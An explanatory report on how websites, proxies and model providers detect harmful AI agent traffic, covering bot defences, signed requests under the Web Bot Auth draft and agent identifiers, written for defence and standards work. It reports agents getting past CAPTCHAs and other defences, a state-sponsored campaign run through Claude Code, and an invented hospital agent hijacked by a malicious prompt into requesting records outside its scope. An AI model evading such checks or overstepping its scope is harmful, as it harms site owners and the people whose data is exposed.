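# Detecting harmful activity by AI agents in network and API traffic

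## How web services have detected bots, and what AI agents change

Much of the traffic that reaches websites comes from software. A conventional bot sends requests by a fixed routine, for example to collect pages for a search index, check every minute that a shop is online, or try stolen passwords on a login form. In an AI agent, a language model chooses each action as it goes, rather than following a script, and carries it out through tools, a browser or APIs. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) add in *Whose Agent Are You?* that an agent's behaviour on a site also varies with its user's instructions, so two visits by the same agent may look quite different.

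When AI agents do harm, the websites they visit, the networks they cross and the companies that supply their models all hold some evidence of it. Detection uses that evidence to identify harmful activity, preferably without blocking legitimate activity. Site owners have been distinguishing bots from people since the 1990s, so their methods are the natural starting point.

### The path of a request

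When a customer asks an agent to buy running shoes for under £80, the agent's software sends the instruction to a language model, usually one hosted by a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model returns an action, such as opening a shop's search page. The software requests the page from the shop, sends its text or a screenshot to the model, and gets the next action. This repeats until the order goes through. The purchase therefore leaves one record at the shop and another at the model provider. In most set-ups, only the agent's operator (the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it) holds both.

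The request to the shop uses HTTP, the web's protocol for requesting pages and submitting forms. Each request carries headers, which are lines of information about the client and the request, such as the browser's name, the preferred language, and a cookie that links the request to an earlier visit. Programs often skip the web page and use an API (application programming interface), through which a service accepts requests for data or actions. The service commonly gives each customer an API key, a secret string that the client attaches to its requests. The service uses the key to identify the account and check what it is allowed to do. It cannot determine from the key whether a person, a script or an agent is using it, and anyone who steals the key gets the same rights.

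Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the exchange between client and server, but the connection opens with an unencrypted message, the Client Hello, in which the client lists the encryption methods it supports. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues, 2026) explains that the contents and order of that list are often characteristic of particular software. An internet provider between the two ends can read the Client Hello and the IP addresses, and can measure the timing and volume of the traffic, but it cannot read the headers, the API key or the page.

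The receiving service, meaning the website or API, has the decrypted request and the history of the account or session. It does not have the customer's instruction or a record of what the agent did elsewhere. Many sites also put a reverse proxy in front of their servers, run by a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai, which accepts the connection, decrypts it, filters it and passes it on. Such a company has the same view as the receiving service, but for many sites. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) traced the addresses of the million most popular domains and found that 40% of those it could match were on Cloudflare's network.

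The model provider has the instruction, any page content the software forwards, and the actions the model returns. It has these for all its customers, but it may not see the web requests themselves. With ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, the provider also operates the browser, so it has records of both. If an operator runs a freely downloadable model on private machines, there is no model provider to observe any of this.

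Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) discuss an example in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored, using its Claude Code agent against around thirty organisations. Anthropic could see the whole campaign because the group ran it through Claude Code, whereas each target would have seen only the part directed at it.

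### robots.txt

The oldest defence is the Robots Exclusion Protocol, now an internet standard (RFC 9309), which lets a site owner state in a text file called robots.txt which crawlers may fetch which pages. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) dates the practice to 1994. A line naming GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, followed by "Disallow: /" asks it to stay off the entire site. Nothing enforces the request, so it works only on a client whose developers have programmed it to fetch the file, look for its own name and comply.

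Many site owners make the request anyway. In August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular sites and 25.2% of the top thousand barred GPTBot completely, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025).

Whether crawlers obey robots.txt depends a good deal on who runs them. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) set up two websites whose robots.txt files barred AI crawlers and logged every visit for six months. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven complied. The researchers also examined assistants that fetch pages at a user's request. The built-in assistants of ChatGPT and Meta complied, but of 23 crawlers that third parties ran behind apps in ChatGPT's store, 20 never fetched robots.txt. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) also finds that AI assistants and AI search crawlers are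 among the more compliant categories of bot, and that compliance across bots falls as the instructions get stricter, from asking bots to slow down to barring them.

Later figures look worse, but most come from TollBit, which sells bot monitoring and content licensing to publishers and so has an interest in the problem. TollBit (2025) reported that 3.3% of AI bot requests violated robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday, using TollBit's data, reported a share of 30% for the fourth quarter of 2025. PPC Land (2026) relays a TollBit finding that about 15% of AI page fetchers reached forbidden addresses on European sites in the first half of 2026. This figure covers one kind of bot in one region, so it does not show that compliance has recovered.

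Part of the rise reflects a dispute over what robots.txt covers. In December 2025, OpenAI removed from its documentation the promise that ChatGPT-User, its page fetcher, would comply with the file. Its reason was that a person has asked for the page. Google's documentation treats its own user-triggered fetchers in much the same way, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots comply. TollBit counts any request to a forbidden address as a bypass, whatever the operator's stated policy. Because operators disagree about whether robots.txt applies to agents acting for a user, a breach by such an agent is weak evidence of bad intent.

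### Filters, challenges and fingerprints

A site can refuse to serve a crawler instead of asking it to stay away, so that the crawler's developer no longer decides whether to comply. The simplest filter reads the User-Agent header, where the client gives its name, and rejects names on a list. This still relies on the client to identify itself truthfully.

IP reputation relies on the client's network address, which is harder to choose at will. A site, or a company it pays, scores addresses by where they are hosted and what they have done before, and treats those in data centres or with a record of attacks as suspicious. The method assumes that bots and people connect from different addresses. An agent running on its owner's laptop uses the owner's home address, so it benefits from that address's good reputation.

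Rate limits cap how many requests one address, account or key may send in a given time. They work against clients that need many requests to do damage, such as a crawler copying a million pages, provided the service can count those requests together. An agent that needs only twenty well-chosen requests may never reach the limit.

A CAPTCHA sets a puzzle that is meant to be easy for a person and hard for a program. Newer versions, such as Google's reCAPTCHA v3, skip the puzzle and score the visitor from cursor movements, cookies and device history. A related method, proof of work, makes the visitor's computer perform a calculation before the page loads. This increases the computation needed to crawl on a large scale and blocks programs that cannot run the page's code, but it does not test whether the visitor is human.

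A fingerprint is a set of traits of a connection, request or session that tends to recur for one kind of client. These traits can include the contents of the Client Hello, the headers, and the fonts and screen size that a script on the page can read. Fingerprinting works if automation leaves traces that an ordinary browser lacks. Gundelach and colleagues found that, of the popular sites they successfully scanned, 46% looked for browser properties that only automation tools add.

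Fayolle and colleagues tried most of these defences on the same set of clients. In early 2026 they ran simple scrapers (programs that download raw pages), scripted browsers and AI agents against test sites, each protected by a different defence. They counted a visit as successful if the client filled in and submitted a form. Agents appear several times in the counts below because the researchers varied the model and the settings.

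| Defence | Scrapers that got through | Scripted browsers that got through | AI agent configurations that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 16 of 16 |
| User-agent filter | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 16 of 16 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 10 of 16 |
| Prosopo (CAPTCHA) | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 16 |
| Anubis (proof of work) | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 16 of 16 |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 14 of 16 |

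The most informative row is the one for Turnstile, Cloudflare's mostly invisible alternative to a CAPTCHA, which stopped every scripted client but let nearly all the agents in. Prosopo performed best, but OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Claude for Chrome with one of its two models got past every defence, including combinations of several. The numbers are small, and the traffic from local tools came from university addresses with a clean record, which probably helped it get through. Cloudflare's free bot-fighting mode let even the crudest scrapers through, apparently for that reason. On the other hand, the agents ran on models that their makers have since replaced with stronger ones.

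Defences also work only on sites that turn them on. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024, first as an ordinary browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, and found that 14% blocked the crawlers. The true share was higher, because another 15% blocked the researchers' tool under any name. Only 5.7% of the Cloudflare customers whose settings the researchers could infer had turned on the company's one-click block for AI bots.

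Those figures are out of date. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025 (*Towards an Agent-First Web*, 2026). The newest comparable scan, which Gundelach and colleagues ran in February and March 2026, used ordinary automated browsers rather than AI agents. About 15% of the top 10,000 sites refused a version of Chromium that runs without a window and is identified as such in its headers, while about 7% refused the other browsers tested. Most of this extra blocking depended on the headers. When the researchers changed them to match a normal browser's, the windowless version got into three-quarters of the sites that had refused only that version and that responded again.

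CAPTCHAs are far from universal. *Broken Gates* (2026) reports reCAPTCHA v3, the most common product it counted, on 24,073 of about 350,000 landing pages, or about 7%. This is a lower bound on the share of sites that use it, because sites tend to reserve such checks for their login and sign-up pages.

### Why "human or bot?" no longer settles the matter

All of these enforced defences sort clients into people and machines. For a long time, this worked well enough to separate wanted clients from unwanted ones, because a site owner could make exceptions for a short list of well-behaved crawlers, mainly Google's, and treat other automation as a nuisance.

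PPC Land reported that bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in the week to 5 June 2026. Most AI traffic still comes from crawlers gathering training data, but traffic from agents that click and fill in forms is growing faster. Fortune (2026) cites an increase of 7,851% in a year, a figure from HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection. The percentage is so large mostly because there was little such traffic to begin with, but the traffic is clearly growing.

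The agent buying running shoes from the shop is a customer, and the shop loses a sale by blocking it. Another agent looks at the same product pages, then tests the checkout for a flaw that would expose other people's orders. Both are automated, and both may run in a real browser, use an IP address with a good reputation, and get past a CAPTCHA. A perfect bot detector would give them the same score, and would rate a human attacker as less suspicious than either. Human and automated activity can also mix in one session, because an agent such as Claude for Chrome works inside its owner's browser, where a person may log in, hand over to the agent, and take over again to pay.

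Cloudflare has already moved away from the binary. PPC Land describes a July 2026 policy that sorts AI traffic by purpose into search, training, and agents acting for a person in real time, with separate controls for each. From 15 September, new sites on its network block training and agent traffic by default on pages that carry advertisements. This gives site owners finer control over classes of bot, but it puts an agent buying shoes and an agent breaking in in the same class, since both act in real time.

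### The questions a detector has to answer

Mittelsteadt and colleagues replace the single question with six. They had cyberattacks on organisations in mind, but the list serves for lesser harms too. In a slightly different order from theirs:

1. Is this activity agentic, or is a person directing it? The receiving service can look for an answer in connections, headers and behaviour.
2. Who is responsible for the agent, and on whose authority does it act? An address or a self-chosen name is only a claim. A cryptographic signature on each request, as in the proposed standard Web Bot Auth, lets the service check who sent it.
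3. Is the agent within its authorised boundaries? These make up its scope, the set of actions and data it has permission to use.
4. Is its behaviour malicious?
5. If this is an attack, what techniques does it use, and which models and other components lie behind it? The model provider may know far more about this than the target.
6. Is it an isolated incident or part of a coordinated campaign? One service's logs can rarely settle that.

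The answers are largely independent of one another. A signature can show that a request came from a known company's agent, but not what the agent is doing. An agent can stay within the scope its operator set and still do harm if the operator is using it to steal. Scope also depends on both the user's permission to act and the receiving service's permission to enter, which can conflict. When ChatGPT-User opens a page that robots.txt forbids, the user has authorised the visit but the site has not. The service can usually check only the permission it granted. It can tell that an account is allowed to place orders, but not that the customer asked only for a price comparison.

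A service would also want to notice more than strictly "malicious" activity. Unwanted scraping is copying content against the owner's wishes or in quantities that burden the site. Liu and colleagues mention reports of AI crawlers overwhelming smaller sites much as a deliberate flood of traffic would. Account and payment abuse includes trying stolen passwords, buying up tickets for resale and paying with other people's cards. Intrusion means gaining access to systems or data that the service has not opened to the client, as the group using Claude Code set out to do. An agent exceeds its task when it acts outside its scope without anyone wanting it to, for instance by placing an order when its instructions were to compare prices. The traffic may look normal, and the operator's record of the instruction may be the only evidence that something went wrong.

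Two measures describe the mistakes that any detector for these harms will make. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. When harmful cases are rare, precision can be low even if the false positive rate is also low.

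## How signed requests prove who sent automated traffic

A site can't reliably tell whose bot is visiting from the User-Agent header, because anyone can copy it. The IP address is often not much better, because an operator that rents servers from a cloud company shares that company's addresses with other customers. At a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, Chris Needham of the BBC said that bots made 23% of requests to bbc.com, that few of them published their network details, and that they often ran on the same cloud infrastructure, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025).

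Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the IETF, lets operators cryptographically sign each request their agents send. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an existing standard for signing chosen parts of an HTTP message. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft dated 1 September 2026, sets out the protocol. Thibault Meunier works at Cloudflare and Sandor Major at Google, both companies with a large stake in how websites treat bots.

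### Publishing the key

The operator first generates a key pair, two linked numbers called the private key and the public key. The operator keeps the private key, which produces signatures, on the machines that send its agents' requests. The public key can check signatures but not produce them, so the operator can safely publish it.

The operator then publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at the fixed path `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory` on its own domain. The file can list several keys, each with its type and, optionally, the dates when it is valid. In the draft's example, the key is valid for thirty days and other servers may keep a copy of the file for one day. Each key also has an identifier, the keyid, which is a hash (a short digest) of the key. Anyone can recompute the hash, so an operator cannot give a key a misleading identifier.

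A public directory suits agents because they may visit sites their operators have never dealt with, and one file works for every site. With API keys, an operator would need a separate secret for each site and would have to replace each one from time to time.

The receiving service identifies the operator by the address of the directory rather than by the key, so the operator can change keys regularly while each site's records and rules for that address continue to apply. To change keys, the operator publishes the new key beside the old one, starts signing with it, and later removes the old one.

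Meunier and Major also allow an operator to publish its keys at another HTTPS address, but this is weaker evidence that the keys belong to the domain's operator. The encrypted connection confirms which host supplied the file, but different customers of a shared host may control different paths. The IETF reserves the well-known path for the domain's operator.

### One request from start to finish

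Suppose the operator of a shopping assistant controls `assistant.example`, and its agent asks `shop.example` for running shoes under £80. The following request adapts a test case from the draft. The `Signature-Input` header is wrapped here but is actually a single line.

```
GET /shoes?max=80 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
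  ;created=1790856000;expires=1790856300
  ;keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U"
  ;tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:[the signature, encoded as text]:
```

Signature-Agent gives the domain that holds the key directory. Signature-Input lists the covered components, which are the parts of the request that the signature protects, followed by details about the signature. Here the components are the shop's host name, which RFC 9421 calls `@authority`, and the Signature-Agent entry. The created and expires values, in seconds since the start of 1970, represent noon UTC on 1 October 2026 and five minutes later. The tag distinguishes this Web Bot Auth signature from other uses of RFC 9421. A request can carry several signatures, so the label `sig1` links the matching entries in the three headers.

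Before sending the request, the agent's software assembles the text to be signed. Each covered component gets a line with its name and value, and a final line repeats the details from Signature-Input:

```
"@authority": shop.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://assistant.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
  ;created=1790856000;expires=1790856300
  ;keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U"
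  ;tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The last entry is again a single line. The software feeds this text and the private key into a signature algorithm, such as Ed25519, and puts the result in the Signature header. It does not send the assembled text. The shop has to rebuild that from the request it receives, which is how it detects changes. It proceeds as follows:

1. The shop's server reads the three headers. If it cannot parse them, it may reject the request as malformed.
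2. It looks for a key with the given keyid among those it has stored for `assistant.example`. If it has none, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection. It must not follow a redirect to another address.
3. It rebuilds the three-line text, using its own host name as it appears in the request, the Signature-Agent value, and the details in Signature-Input.
4. It uses the public key to check the signature against that text, and checks that the signature has not expired.

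Meunier and Major distinguish three outcomes. The request is verified if every check passes, invalid if the signature, key or times fail, and unverified if the shop could not get enough information to decide, for instance because the directory was offline. They advise sites to treat an unverified request as one signal among others, since a failed fetch is not evidence of bad intent.

In step 2, the shop must look up the key together with the address that published it. If it searched by keyid alone, an attacker could publish a key at its own address, let the shop store it, and then sign a request that names `assistant.example` as the signer. The shop would find the attacker's key, confirm the signature, and attribute the request to the shopping assistant. The assistant's operator could not notice or prevent this, because the shop would never consult the operator's directory.

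Fetching the directory is risky because the client chooses the address. A malicious client could direct the shop's server to a huge file or to a system inside the shop's private network. The draft therefore recommends limiting the size and duration of each fetch and blocking private network addresses.

### Altered and replayed requests

The signature in the example covers the minimum the draft requires. An operator can cover more of the request, such as the method (whether the request fetches a page or submits data) and the full address with its search terms. The shop's protection depends heavily on what the signature covers.

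| Change to the request | Minimum signature | Signature that also covers the method and full address |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sends it to a different site | Fails | Fails |
| Someone names a different signer | Fails | Fails |
| Someone moves the expiry time to 12:30 | Fails | Fails |
| Someone asks for another page at the same shop | Passes | Fails |
| Someone changes the request from fetching to submitting | Passes | Fails |
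| Someone changes the submitted data | Passes | Passes, unless the signature also covers a digest of the data |
| Someone sends an exact copy at 12:03 | Passes | Passes, unless the shop checks for repeats |
| Someone sends an exact copy at 12:06 | Fails | Fails |

A minimum signature therefore works like a temporary pass for the whole site. Anyone who copied the shoe search could attach its signature to a request for the checkout page, and the signature would still verify until 12:05. Five minutes is a short lifetime, since the draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours.

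The signature is hard to copy because the encrypted connection hides it from outsiders. Dennis Jackson raised this point on the group's mailing list in April 2025, and Meunier (2025) agreed that encryption reduced the risk of impersonation. Those who can copy the signature are mainly parties with access to the decrypted request, such as the shop's staff, a reverse proxy, or someone who gains access to logs of the headers.

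To stop exact copies of a signed request, the agent can include a nonce, a random value that it uses only once, and the site can reject any nonce it has already received. If a request has no nonce, the site can refuse it and ask for a new signature that includes one. The site must store every nonce until its signature expires and share the record among all the servers that might receive a copy. This is a considerable burden for a large site, which may have thousands of servers, and Meunier and Major let each site decide whether to take it on.

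There are also practical reasons for requiring signatures to cover so little of a request. Most automated requests fetch pages and submit nothing, so requiring a digest of submitted data would add work for little benefit. Proxies sometimes reorder the search terms in an address, which would invalidate a signature over the full address. The draft discourages operators from reusing one signature for many requests, but an operator whose signatures cover only the host name still complies. A site that relies on signatures for anything sensitive, such as placing orders, would have to require them to cover more of the request.

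Signing every request also takes computing time for both the agent and the site. A site can reduce this by verifying one signature and then giving the agent a session credential, much like the cookie that keeps a person logged in. But anyone who steals the credential can use it, so the draft recommends that it expire no later than the signature it replaces.

### Stolen keys and missing headers

Stealing the private key gives an attacker much more power than copying a signature, because the attacker can then sign any request to any site and have it verify as coming from the operator.

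Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key immediately. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but a site that has stored a copy may keep accepting signatures until it next refreshes the file, which could take a day under the storage period in the draft's example. The operator has no way to warn sites sooner. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that acts faster, but these mainly limit the reuse of old signatures, because a thief with the key can keep making new ones.

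If a site cannot reach an operator's directory, it must keep the keys it has already stored. Otherwise, a brief failure at the operator would make all the operator's agents unverifiable at once. The drawback is that a site may also keep a stolen key for longer after the operator removes it, if the site cannot fetch the updated file.

A reverse proxy that removes the signature headers turns a signed request into an ordinary unsigned one, and the server behind it cannot tell that this happened. If the proxy changes the host name before forwarding the request, a valid signature fails because the server checks it against text containing the new name. Under the draft, proxies should leave the headers in place. Alternatively, the proxy can verify the signature itself and pass the result to the site over a channel that outsiders cannot write to, but the site then depends on the proxy to do this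 correctly.

A dishonest proxy could also reuse an agent's signatures. If a site uses two proxy companies, one could copy a signed request, send it through the other, and appear to be the agent. The draft forbids this but has no technical means of preventing it, although nonces and signatures that cover more of the request would make it harder.

### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature shows that the holder of a key published at a given address signed the covered parts of the request. It does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. An attacker can register a domain, publish a key there, and send validly signed requests the same day. If a site blocks that domain, the attacker can register another. Meunier and Major accept this limitation because they designed the protocol for honest clients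 that want sites to recognise them.

A signed request gives the site a name for the sender that other parties cannot easily use. The site can then connect requests from the same operator even when they arrive from hundreds of IP addresses, and can apply one rate limit to all of them or check whether the operator's agents comply with robots.txt. Signatures also make impersonation harder, because an impostor cannot produce a valid signature in a well-known company's name without that company's key. At the 2025 meeting, Google's representative said one of the company's motives was to prevent other bots from damaging its crawler's reputation.

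The name usually identifies only a company or product. Suppose two customers use the same shopping assistant, one to buy shoes and the other to probe the checkout for a flaw. The shop receives two valid signatures from `assistant.example` and cannot tell from them which customer each request came from. If it blocks that address, it also blocks the assistant's honest customers. The draft recommends that operators give separate keys and directories to agents they want sites to distinguish, but it discourages keys tied to individual people because sites could use them to track a person across the web.

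The signature also doesn't change if someone takes control of the agent. If instructions hidden in a web page cause the assistant to place an order its customer never asked for, the assistant's software signs that request like any other.

A chain of services makes attribution even harder. In the draft's example, Alice's agent uses a remote browser run by another company. Her agent signs the request, and the browser adds a second signature that covers the first. The site can confirm that the browser forwarded a request with her agent's signature, but not that her agent authorised the browser to act for it. Separate proposals deal with delegation and with identifiers for individual agents. One companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an operator publish more information about itself in a standard format.

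The working group's charter, published as the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, limits the work to websites that mainly serve people and so excludes APIs, although an API could check the same signatures. Signing also suits agents that run on the operator's own servers much better than agents on personal computers, because a private key shipped inside software on every customer's laptop would be easy to steal. When Major asked in July 2025 how the hosting company Vercel would treat a browser driven by AI, Casey Gowrie of Vercel answered that agents running in data centres should probably be verified, but that he was not sure how to handle the rest.

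A larger gap is that most web requests carry no signature. Meunier and Major warn sites not to draw conclusions from a missing signature, because the request may come from a person, an old bot or an attacker. If an operator has announced that it signs everything, a site can reasonably doubt an unsigned request under that operator's name, although a proxy may have removed the signature headers. Otherwise, the site has to rely on fingerprints and behaviour.

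### From the first drafts to adoption

Meunier published the first two drafts on 15 April 2025 and brought them to the IETF's HTTP group on 14 May. One proposed the key directory, and the other described how crawlers would use it with RFC 9421. He also released a working demonstration in which a Chrome extension acted as the crawler. Jackson asked why the group could not use DPoP, an existing method for a client to prove it holds a key when it uses an access token. Meunier replied that DPoP could also work, but that RFC 9421 was a better starting point while it was still unclear which parts of a request an agent should sign.

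The idea had strong support at first. At the July 2025 meeting in Madrid, 120 people thought the IETF was the right place for the work, one disagreed and six had no opinion. Companies that send automated traffic and companies that receive it both attended. OpenAI wanted to identify its agents so that sites could let them in. Vercel was already verifying more than 100 bots, some by name and address, some by domain records and some cryptographically, and wanted a single method to replace these. The IETF formed a working group in October (*WG Action*).

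The minutes of the group's first meeting, held in Montréal in November, record that several participants wanted to agree on the problem before discussing a solution (IETF, 2025). Brian Campbell suggested mutual TLS, in which the client proves its identity while opening the encrypted connection, as a less demanding approach. The draft's reason for signing the request itself is that the signature can pass through a proxy, whereas a TLS connection ends there. The chairs abandoned the planned presentations. According to slides from the same week, the IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter*, the group had no clear view of its scope and planned to write down its requirements first.

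The main specification was originally due to go to the IETF's approving body in April 2026. That month the group was still discussing what the protocol was for, with the help of a list of possible uses compiled by Mark Nottingham. Meanwhile, a major revision of the proposal merged the two drafts, based identity on the operator's address instead of the key, and required every signed request to carry the Signature-Agent header.

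The working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, according to the document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Adoption means the group will develop the draft, but does not make it a standard. The text may still change considerably.

Some operators already sign requests, though the specification is still a draft. Meunier and Major note that existing deployments still send an older form of the Signature-Agent header, which sites may continue to accept, and developers have written implementations in PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust. The draft gives no figures for how many agents sign or how many sites check, so it provides little evidence of how much harmful traffic signatures would currently help to trace.

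### Could signing create gatekeepers?

The most persistent objection is that signed requests could disadvantage anyone who does not sign, or whose signature nobody recognises. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, describes the concern that sites may begin to require authentication from all bots once a standard method exists. This would make it harder for new bots to get started and could concentrate the market around a few established ones. Companies that run reverse proxies would have particular influence because their default settings apply to so many sites.

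In Montréal, Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot run by Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, that checks what prices shops offer anonymous shoppers. If the bot has to identify itself, a shop can block it or show it different prices. Gillmor also doubted that signing would end the contest between sites and the bots that evade them. If the contest continues, he argued, the main effect of signing would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper expected commercial companies to cope and was more concerned about well-meaning independent operators with little money. She also argued that sites care about what a bot does, and that its identity is a poor substitute for that.

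Meunier conceded in Montréal that the proposal had jumped to a solution, but said that he too wanted bots to have fair access to the web. The current draft partly reflects this. An operator needs a web address and a key, but does not have to register with anyone or pay a third party. According to the draft, the protocol also gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently.

Nottingham adds that the present system already favours large operators, because small ones usually rent their IP addresses and lose their reputation when they change addresses. A signature would let them keep it. He also points out that some bots belong to companies far more powerful than the sites they visit, so giving sites better controls does not always favour the stronger party.

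These replies are convincing that signing is easy, but weaker on how a new sender becomes trusted. A student can publish a key in an afternoon, but no site has any reason to trust the student's domain. Nottingham acknowledged in Montréal that bots would build up reputations over time, with a risk of centralisation. The advice about unsigned requests is also not binding, because the draft lets sites and proxies decide how to handle them.

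The working group's charter includes some safeguards. An early version, *DRAFT Charter*, ruled out new "choke points" around the identity of non-browser clients. The milder approved text requires the group to take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to publish guidance that addresses the effects on the openness of the web. The charter also excludes any work on tracking bots' reputations. This leaves decisions about which bots deserve trust to whoever maintains the lists, rather than to the IETF, and the large proxy companies are well placed to maintain them. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, admitted after the Montréal discussion that many people in the room disagreed with the charter and that the chairs had perhaps moved too quickly.

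*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes an alternative that would hide which bot is making a request. An operator first registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that the operator meets a published policy, such as being a registered company, and then issues an endorsement. When the bot visits a new site, it proves that it holds a valid endorsement and has not already used it there in the current period. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the fact being proved. In return, the bot receives a credential that allows a limited number of requests. The site can enforce the limit, but it cannot use the credential to identify the bot or link one visit to another.

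This would prevent a shop from using the credential to single out the Consumer Reports bot, but it would also make signatures much less useful for detecting harm. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a site could not audit a particular bot's behaviour or put it on a block list, and would find it harder to notice patterns such as repeated attempts with stolen passwords. An operator could also collect several credentials if registration were cheap. They describe the design as early work that has not had significant security analysis.

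Under the proposal, anchors would still act as gatekeepers by deciding which operators qualify. Rescorla and Barnes expect the system to work most simply with a small number of anchors. They compare anchors to the certificate authorities that vouch for websites, and suggest that a large content delivery network could act as its own anchor. Such a company could still refuse a bot altogether, but it could not easily refuse the bot for one customer and admit it for another.

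The working group's July 2026 agenda allotted 40 minutes to each of the two proposals (IETF, 2026). The group adopted the signed-request draft about six weeks later.

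## Identifiers that link an agent to an owner and its permissions

A valid signature from `assistant.example` shows which company's agent sent a request, but not which of the company's agents it was, who it was working for, or what it was allowed to do. An agent identifier, a lasting and verifiable credential for one agent, would supply this information.

Many agents currently use a person's identity instead of their own. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people routinely giving their passwords to agents. The service then logs the agent's actions as the customer's. API keys cause a similar problem, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

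### What a scheme needs

Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that a scheme needs three parts to be useful for detection: an identifier, data about the agent, and a registry.

The identifier is a string of letters and numbers that stays the same across visits and services. Ideally it belongs to a single deployed copy of an agent, so two hospitals that use the same product would have different identifiers. A session cookie also links an agent's requests, but it expires and works at only one site.

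The metadata attached to an agent's identifier covers who developed the agent, who hosts it, who authorised it, which model it uses and what it is allowed to do. The agent usually sends both in a signed token. The receiving service checks the token's signature much as it would check a signed request.

The registry issues and revokes identifiers and keeps their details up to date. It also lets a service check claims in the token, such as a claim that a customer's bank has authorised the agent to make payments.

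An operator can revoke one agent's credential without affecting its other agents. How quickly the revocation takes effect depends on how often services check the registry. A service that checks on every request detects a revocation immediately, but it cannot verify any agents while the registry is offline, and whoever runs the registry can see which services each agent visits. If the service stores the registry's responses instead, revocation takes effect late, as it does with stored keys under Web Bot Auth.

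Revoking an agent's access also has to cover every tool and service it can use. Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents discussed how isolating one machine may not stop a compromised agent that can use several tools and services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

Agents can start other agents, so the metadata may also need to record a delegation chain, which runs from the person who gave the original permission to the agent making the request. Suppose a hospital clerk can submit insurance claims and read patient records, but gives an agent permission only to submit claims. That agent starts a second one to attach documents. The second agent's credential should point to the first agent's, which should point to the clerk's. The insurer can then check that each link is genuine and that no agent has more permissions than whoever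 delegated to it. If the second agent's credential allows it to read records, the check should fail, because the first agent did not have that permission.

### A hospital's claims agent

Mittelsteadt and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented hospital, Tokenridge General, which uses an agent to submit insurance claims. The hospital registers the agent with an identity provider, a service that confirms its users' identities. The provider issues a signed token containing the identifier Agent85CTQ. The token lists the agent's status as active, its authorising organisation as Tokenridge General, its model as OpenModel-7B and its scope as submitting claims. It also contains a credential from Angela Smith, the employee who delegated authority to the agent.

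The agent contacts the API of an insurer, LLMutual, and presents the token. The insurer's server verifies the signature and queries the registry to check whether Agent85CTQ is active and legitimately issued. It then compares the request with the declared scope and allows it.

While submitting a claim, the agent also requests the patient's past insurance records, which are outside its scope. The insurer's security team notices and blocks the agent. The team warns the health sector's security information-sharing body that Agent85CTQ may be compromised, and contacts the hospital named in the token. The hospital's logs show that the agent had read a malicious prompt that hijacked it. The hospital shuts the agent down and begins a security review.

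The agent identifier lets the insurer give this agent narrower permissions than the hospital as a whole. The insurer can also use it to find out which agent to block and whom to call. Even without the identifier, the insurer could have prevented the record requests by limiting the hospital's account to submitting claims, but staff may need that account to look up past records.

This is also an easy case because the hijacked agent requested something outside its scope. If the malicious prompt had made it submit inflated claims, every request would have matched the token, and the insurer would have had to examine the claims themselves to catch them. Enterprise Security Tech reports that official guidance on agents includes similar scenarios, in which compromised agents with excessive permissions approve payments or change contracts while their actions look legitimate in audit logs.

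### How an identifier becomes evidence

An identifier lets a service connect one agent's requests over weeks or months, even if the agent's IP address changes. The service can then build a baseline of the agent's normal behaviour and look for unusual timing, volume or use of data. Agents that exist for only a few minutes, which NIST describes as common, leave too little history for an individual baseline, so the service would have to compare them with other agents from the same operator.

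After an incident, investigators can use the identifier to find the agent's actions in the logs of each service it visited, and use the delegation chain to find any other agents it started. If several organisations record the same identifier, they can tell they are dealing with the same agent. Two industry coalitions emphasised the need for such records in comments to NIST. Kotz reports that the coalitions want logs to distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did, so that organisations can assign responsibility when something goes wrong.

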